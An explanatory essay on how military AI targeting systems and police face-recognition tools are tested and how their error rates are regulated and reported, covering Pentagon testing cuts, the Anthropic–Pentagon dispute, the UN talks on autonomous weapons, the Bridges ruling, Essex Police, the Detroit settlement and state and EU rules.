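The rules on feasible precautions apply to every attack, whatever software an army uses, so they cover Maven and any system like Lavender. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists them among the rules that already bind states that use autonomous weapons. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In its own manual, the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

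This duty does not require anyone to measure a system's errors, but a commander's knowledge of those errors affects which checks are reasonable. In the invented example of the military trucks, precision fell from 80 per cent in the test to 27 per cent in a market town. An officer who knows about this fall has good reason to want another source before firing, and would find it hard to claim there was no doubt about the target, while one who has seen only the test result may honestly think the software's report is enough. An army that never measures a system's errors in the field therefore makes it easier for its officers to act lawfully on bad information.

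American law adds little on testing or reporting errors. Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the steps that lead to a strike. In spring 2026, Hegseth told senators that the military follows the law and that humans make the decisions. Both statements could have been true even if no one had measured how often the software was wrong.

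### Who is left to run the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's buyers would judge whether it worked. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and sets standards for the data that the services collect once the weapons are in use. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work there.

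The cut leaves fewer independent people to check the services' work at a time when the Pentagon is buying more AI. It does not prove that testing has got worse, because the services run most of the tests themselves. The use of AI in the war with Iran prompted experts to warn that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, test infrastructure and evaluation processes to verify such systems independently, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, who might have caught some of the mistakes that testers missed.

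Oliverio reported warnings from witnesses at the 16 September 2026 congressional hearing on AI targeting, who were as worried about speed as about accuracy because people may not be able to authenticate targets as fast as software produces them. Testers can measure this by giving staff more and more targets per hour and recording when they start to miss planted errors. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires officials to verify that the weapon's training and controls let operators exercise appropriate judgement, but it does not require this for software that only recommends targets.

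Some testing capacity may return under Trump's memorandum, which calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for standard testing methods within 120 days. Officials are to review those methods before publishing them "where appropriate", so outsiders may learn how the Pentagon tests its systems, though not necessarily how well those systems perform.

Congress is considering a more radical change, a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise it, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth signed a plan on 30 September 2026 that aims to create a similar command by October 2027. Until then, a joint task force is to handle operational testing, training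 and deployment.

Users are well placed to test a weapon because they know the terrain and the enemy and can get a fault fixed in days. But a command that buys, fields and tests the same drones has a reason to pass them, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1983. As of October 2026, only the Senate's bill contained the provision, and it was uncertain whether the final law would include it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to use the same bill to add safeguards.

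### Anthropic's objection

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed about who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract terms that would have removed its safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons.

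In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reliability as a reason. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them. Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written on X that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

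Neither man gave an error rate, and they mostly agreed on what the military should do now. They disagreed about who should make the final decision. Anthropic knows how its models fail, but unlike the military, it cannot test them with a particular sensor against a particular enemy. If the tests in Directive 3000.09 work as written, an unreliable model should fail them, and the supplier's veto adds little. The veto matters more if the Pentagon has too few testers.

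The administration has since tried to rule out such vetoes. In his memorandum, Trump tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. He also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with external regulators.

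The dispute also did not cover the use of Claude that is known in most detail. Sources told Lyngaas that Claude was among the tools that flagged potential targets in Iran. If people approved each target, as the Pentagon maintains, Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied.

### The European exemption and the UN talks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their products are. Article 2 exempts systems that states or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer sells the same vehicle detector to an army and a border police force, the Act covers the police use. EU lawmakers justified the exemption partly by arguing that international law is better suited to regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

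No treaty specifically covers the subject. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

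The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before. The Greek site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them.

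A treaty that required autonomous weapons to be predictable could lead to testing requirements. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, and a state could hardly show that a weapon was predictable without measuring its errors in the conditions where it would be used. Negotiators would still have to agree on how much error is acceptable in a predictable weapon. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so even a strict treaty might not cover Maven or Lavender as long as a person approves each target, however quickly.

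### The argument over secrecy

Armed forces have a serious reason to keep error rates secret, because an enemy can use them. Suppose a hypothetical detector finds 80 per cent of vehicles on open ground, 60 per cent in woods and 25 per cent under camouflage nets. If an enemy spread his vehicles evenly among the three, the detector would find 55 per cent of them. If he knew the rate for each, he would put all his vehicles under nets. The detector would then find only 25 per cent, and soldiers might die because of the vehicles it missed.

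This argument supports withholding the breakdown by conditions, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the average. An enemy who knows that the detector finds 55 per cent of vehicles still does not know where to hide. A yearly figure for the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, which is the number that matters most to civilians, would not help him hide either. An enemy can also discover some weaknesses by trial and error, as the Russians who repaint their trucks are trying to do, so secrecy may only delay him. Armed forces also withhold more than error rates. For example, the Pentagon has not released the targeting doctrine of April 2026, although it is unclassified.

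One proposal is to let outside testers with security clearances examine the systems and publish only whether each one passed. They could use classified images and keep the results for each condition secret. But a pass means little unless the public knows the limit the system had to meet, so this proposal also requires someone to set a number. The testers would also have to choose the test images, because a developer could otherwise leave out images with camouflage nets.

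Another option is to report to legislatures, in secret where necessary. The defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to send Congress a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A list of approvals does not show how often the weapons are wrong, and software that only recommends targets may not appear on it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Members who hear the answers in a closed session cannot repeat them, but they can refuse to fund a system. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons to be transparent.

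The third remedy, disclosure after an incident, has a precedent. Britain published findings on the Patriot battery that shot down one of its Tornados in 2003, including how the system had misclassified the aircraft. The information was sensitive because the weapon was still in service, but publishing it let other operators and the public learn from the mistake. Such disclosure explains how an error happened but not how common such errors are, and it covers only errors that someone notices. It also needs a deadline, as the long wait for the Pentagon's report on the Minab strike shows.

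## What police rules require on testing and reporting errors

Police rules on face recognition lead to more public error figures than military rules do, but they rarely set a limit on error.

| Rule | Who measures error | In what conditions | Against what limit | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British equality duty, as applied in the *Bridges* case | The police force or a tester it hires | Not specified | None | Whoever the force chooses |
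| Planned British framework | Independent testers | Not yet announced | Not yet announced | Not yet announced |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Mainly the developer | Those of the intended use | "Appropriate" accuracy, without a figure | Buyers and regulators |
| Detroit settlement | The police, by auditing old cases | Real investigations | No arrest on a match alone | Prosecutors, if an arrest lacked other evidence |
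| Washington State law | The agency and independent testers | Operational ones, for serious decisions | Agencies must address error rates above 1 per cent | The public |

### The Bridges ruling

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest against the arms trade in March 2018. He sued, and in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force had deployed its cameras openly, although POST describes the ruling as one about covert use.

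One fault was that officers had too much discretion. New Law Journal (2020) reports that they had no clear guidance on where they could use the system. The watchlist rules were also too loose, since they let officers add anyone the police wanted intelligence about. The judges required clearer rules on both points. They did not set a maximum watchlist length or a minimum photograph quality, though both affect the number of false matches.

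The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. According to the Law Gazette, it had not done enough to make sure that the software had no racial or gender bias. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, but the judges held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the force from its duty. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, the civil rights group that represented Bridges, notes in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that a public body cannot meet the duty by pointing to a lack of evidence.

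The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force lost because it had not checked. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, a note for local government lawyers, cites the judges' view that the duty concerns process and not outcome. A force can therefore comply by commissioning a proper test and taking the results seriously, whatever error rate the test finds. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, discuss whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm for discrimination. *Bridges* requires the police to take the first step, and they have access to the software that members of the public lack.

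The case also exposed a conflict between protecting privacy and measuring errors. South Wales Police had broken down its alerts by race and sex, but it did not know the racial and sexual make-up of the crowds, because the software deleted the faces of people who did not match. It could therefore count the Black people its system wrongly flagged, but could not calculate what share of Black passers-by they were. The Metropolitan Police has the same problem with its ten false alerts. A test with volunteers avoids this problem, because the testers know who walked past. The two forces later commissioned such a test of their NEC software from the National Physical Laboratory. *Bridges* gave every force a legal reason to do the same, and these tests have produced the most usable error figures in Britain.

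A later case shows how little the law requires of accuracy figures. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. The court found that the force's revised policy placed sufficient legal limits on its use of the cameras. This finding concerns officers' discretion, so a force could meet the standard even with inaccurate software.

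### A threshold from another company's software

Essex Police, which used software from Corsight, tried to meet the equality duty by citing a test of another company's product. In an impact assessment, the force wrote that it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to get equitable false positive rates across demographic groups. Biometric Update reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software.

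Each developer has its own scale for similarity scores, so 0.6 in one product has no fixed relation to 0.6 in another. Suppose one product scores two strangers' faces above 0.6 once in 100 million comparisons, and another does so once in a million. With a watchlist of 2,000 images, the first product would raise a false alert for about one passer-by in 50,000, and the second for about one in 500.

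A finding of equal error rates does not carry over to other thresholds or products either. When the laboratory tested Corsight's software, it found no significant difference in false positives between groups at 55, the threshold Essex used, but found one at 50. A force that borrows a threshold from another product cannot know whether its own software's false positives differ significantly between groups at that threshold.

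The laboratory published its test of the right product in March 2026, after Essex had already made 77 deployments. The force had paused deployments after August 2025. It said one of two studies it commissioned had found a potential bias in correct identifications, while the other had found no statistically relevant bias. It also said the pause was not a direct response to the criticism of its assessment. In March 2026 it said it had revised its policies and procedures and was confident it could start deployments again.

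The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, audited Essex Police in November 2025. It reported a "reasonable" level of assurance for live face recognition and a "high" level for retrospective searches. A month later, the Home Office identified bias in the algorithm that police use for retrospective searches of the national database. The two findings are compatible because the ICO graded compliance with data protection law, not accuracy. But the ICO recommends that all forces routinely test for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist.

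### What British ministers have proposed

No British statute deals specifically with police use of face recognition. The Home Office consulted on one from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It was due to respond within 12 weeks, according to its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), but took until 4 November. In July the chair of a House of Lords committee asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why it was taking so long and why she had let police expand their use of face recognition cameras in the meantime. She replied that a legal basis already existed and that a more robust framework was needed for consistent use across 43 forces, as Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports.

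The government now plans to require rigorous, independent tests of facial recognition for bias by age, gender and race, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new watchdog will advise on standards and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules. Ministers will write a legal code of practice, and a specific law will limit facial recognition to cases where officers believe wanted people could be in the area.

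That last rule could reduce the share of alerts that are wrong more than a modest improvement in the software would. In the earlier example, 50 of 100,000 passers-by were wanted, the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, and 20 per cent of its alerts were wrong. If only five passers-by had been wanted, 71 per cent of the alerts would have been wrong. But "could be present" is a weak test that a force might claim to meet in any city centre.

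The announcement doesn't specify a maximum error rate, test conditions, or a duty to publish the results. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether each application works, how national standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that he wants answers before the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the framework, reaches Parliament. The ICO has also asked for more specific legislation, partly because a new regulator might contradict existing ones (Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use*).

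It is already unclear who would oversee live face recognition in immigration enforcement. The Home Office plans to use it for general immigration enforcement, and its policy lists Webster's office among the external overseers. But Webster told the news organisation Liberty Investigates that he had not been consulted and that this use is outside his remit, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

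Two other plans could produce better figures. One is a registry of the AI tools that police use, listing the steps taken to ensure each tool's reliability before deployment (Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*). If entries name the product and version tested, outsiders could spot another case like Essex's. The other is to buy live facial recognition systems centrally, which Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* suggests could bring common requirements for accuracy and evaluation. Forces that use the same software at the same threshold could also pool their counts. Essex's 353,000 scans without a false alert rule out only rates above about 1 in 118,000, but ten forces with the same record could together rule out rates above about 1 in 1.2 million. However, any flaw in the shared software would affect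 all of them.

### The EU's limits on use and its delayed rules on accuracy

The European Union restricts live face recognition more tightly than Britain does. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from identifying people remotely in public in real time, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
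- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a country must first pass a law that allows it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start using the system without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the people they are looking for, which keeps watchlists short and limits false matches.

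Under the Act, national authorities must report each year how many requests were made for approval of such uses and how the judges decided them, so a country could comply fully without counting false matches.

The Act's duties on high-risk systems would give regulators much more information. Developers must declare a system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and what might reduce it. The system must log each use, including the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt police and border officers from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

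An inspector could use such a log to follow up the matches and work out what share were wrong. The log would not show how many wanted people the system missed, because only the images that matched have to be kept. Developers can also choose a test that favors their system, since the Act does not prescribe a data set or an error limit.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, the Act limits when European police may use live systems but does not require developers to state how accurate those systems are.

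### Detroit's settlement

In June 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. Under the settlement, its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition match, or because a witness picked that person out of a lineup that directly followed a match. Before holding such a lineup, they need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

The rule on lineups is the more important change. Since 2019, the department's policy had allowed officers to use a match only as a lead, but they could still put the matched person in a lineup and treat the witness's choice as confirmation. Williams and Porcha Woodruff were arrested after such lineups.

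The settlement also requires the police to audit cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and to alert prosecutors if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. The audit measures how often officers relied too heavily on the software, not how often the software was wrong, because officers may have had no other evidence for a correct match or some for a wrong one.

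Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and attributes part of the fall to the settlement. But searches were already declining before the settlement in mid-2024. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 50 in the first half of 2024, but they ran only 28 in the whole year. Woodruff's arrest and lawsuit in 2023 probably contributed to the decline.

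Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but not necessarily more accurate results. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced an investigative lead. The other eight may not have been errors, because the database might not have included the person sought. All nine were for Black men, so any mistakes probably affected Black men.

### State laws and what defendants learn

No federal statute sets accuracy rules for American police, and the states differ widely. Vermont bans police from using face recognition except in narrow cases. Washington State allows it under a law that took effect in 2021 and comes closer than the other rules here to setting a numerical limit on errors. An agency must publish a report on its system's false matches and say how it will deal with error rates above 1 per cent in independent tests. The agency must also test the system in operational conditions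 before using it for decisions with serious legal effects.

The law does not specify what the 1 per cent is a share of. If it is a share of faces scanned, a street camera could wrongly flag 1,000 people in a crowd of 100,000 without exceeding the limit. If it is a share of alerts, very few live systems would pass, though the Metropolitan Police's would, with a recorded rate of 0.5 per cent. It also matters whether a system has to meet the limit for each demographic group. The British national database tool, at a threshold of 0.85, had a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent overall and 1.2 per cent for Black women.

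Defendants can sometimes obtain error figures that the public cannot. The US constitution requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, but courts disagree on whether this includes the results of a face search. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had not received the pictures of the other people the face search returned. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of the software, including its error rates and whether these came from tests or real use. Since 2024, Maryland has required prosecutors to tell defendants which systems and databases the police searched.

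Disclosure helps a defence lawyer challenge a particular match, but it produces a poor sample of errors. Only people charged with a crime receive it, and many plead guilty before they can use it. Police never have to explain the search to someone they arrest and release the same day.

### One algorithm, two sets of rules

On 17 November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a six-month trial of face recognition on officers' phones. The trial uses NEC's NeoFace algorithm, which American immigration officers also use in an app called Mobile Fortify, according to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*. The two agencies treat the algorithm's results very differently.

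In London, the app returns the closest match above a threshold, and a trained officer assesses it. Under the force's policy, a match does not establish identity by itself. The system logs every use and its result, but only administrators can see the logs. Officers ran 15 searches in the first 24 hours, according to LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*. At that rate, the trial would produce about 2,700 searches. Even if none of them returned the wrong person, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 1 in 900 searches, so the force will need more data to estimate the rate of rare errors.

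The American rules are harder to determine. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive that required tests for bias and barred officers from taking enforcement action based only on a match. The department removed the directive from its website in 2025, and it is unclear which parts, if any, still bind officers. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it and to monitor it afterwards. Officials can waive these requirements, and the memorandum sets no limit on errors.

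Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that immigration officials had described a match in the app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said they had told the committee that an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted the match. Officers who do this will record almost no false matches, because they reject the evidence that would reveal them. The department is not known to have published an error rate for the app's use in the field.

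### Tested algorithms and unrecorded mistakes

British police and ministers defend face recognition by citing independent tests and the cameras' results. The Home Office says that fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months, and that crime there fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, argues that the technology will be safe with proper oversight and an officer making the final decision. The judges in *Bridges* did not accept an officer's review as a substitute for checking the software, because people also misidentify faces.

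Arrest totals are a poor guide to accuracy. Suffolk's police recorded four arrests across three live deployments in August 2026, but they made two of them during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts. The Croydon figures don't include false alerts, and crime may have fallen there for other reasons. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The forces' own counts of faces and alerts are much more useful if each force counts people the same way and checks its matches.

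Civil-liberties groups argue that forces record too few of their mistakes. Their case is strongest for retrospective searches. British police ran more than 250,000 of these in 2024, but there is no national count of how many led officers to the wrong person. Alvi Choudhury's arrest shows why such a count would be difficult. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before arresting him, but it also acknowledged to him in writing that bias in the software may have contributed. A force that counted only the software's errors could leave his case out. It would be better to record every search that led police to stop or arrest someone, and whether they later ruled that person out, regardless of whether the software or the officers were at fault.

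Big Brother Watch says the promised codes of practice would offer little legal accountability, and wants the government to halt the expansion until safeguards are in place. Along with 11 other groups, it has proposed that police use live face recognition only for strictly defined purposes, such as threats to life, serious crimes and the search for missing people. Each deployment would need approval from a judge or an independent authority, and police could not use the technology at schools, places of worship or protests, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports.

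Some of these limits would also reduce errors by shortening watchlists and placing cameras where a wanted person is likely to be. The objection to cameras at protests would apply even to a system that made no mistakes, since it would be better at identifying the people who attend.
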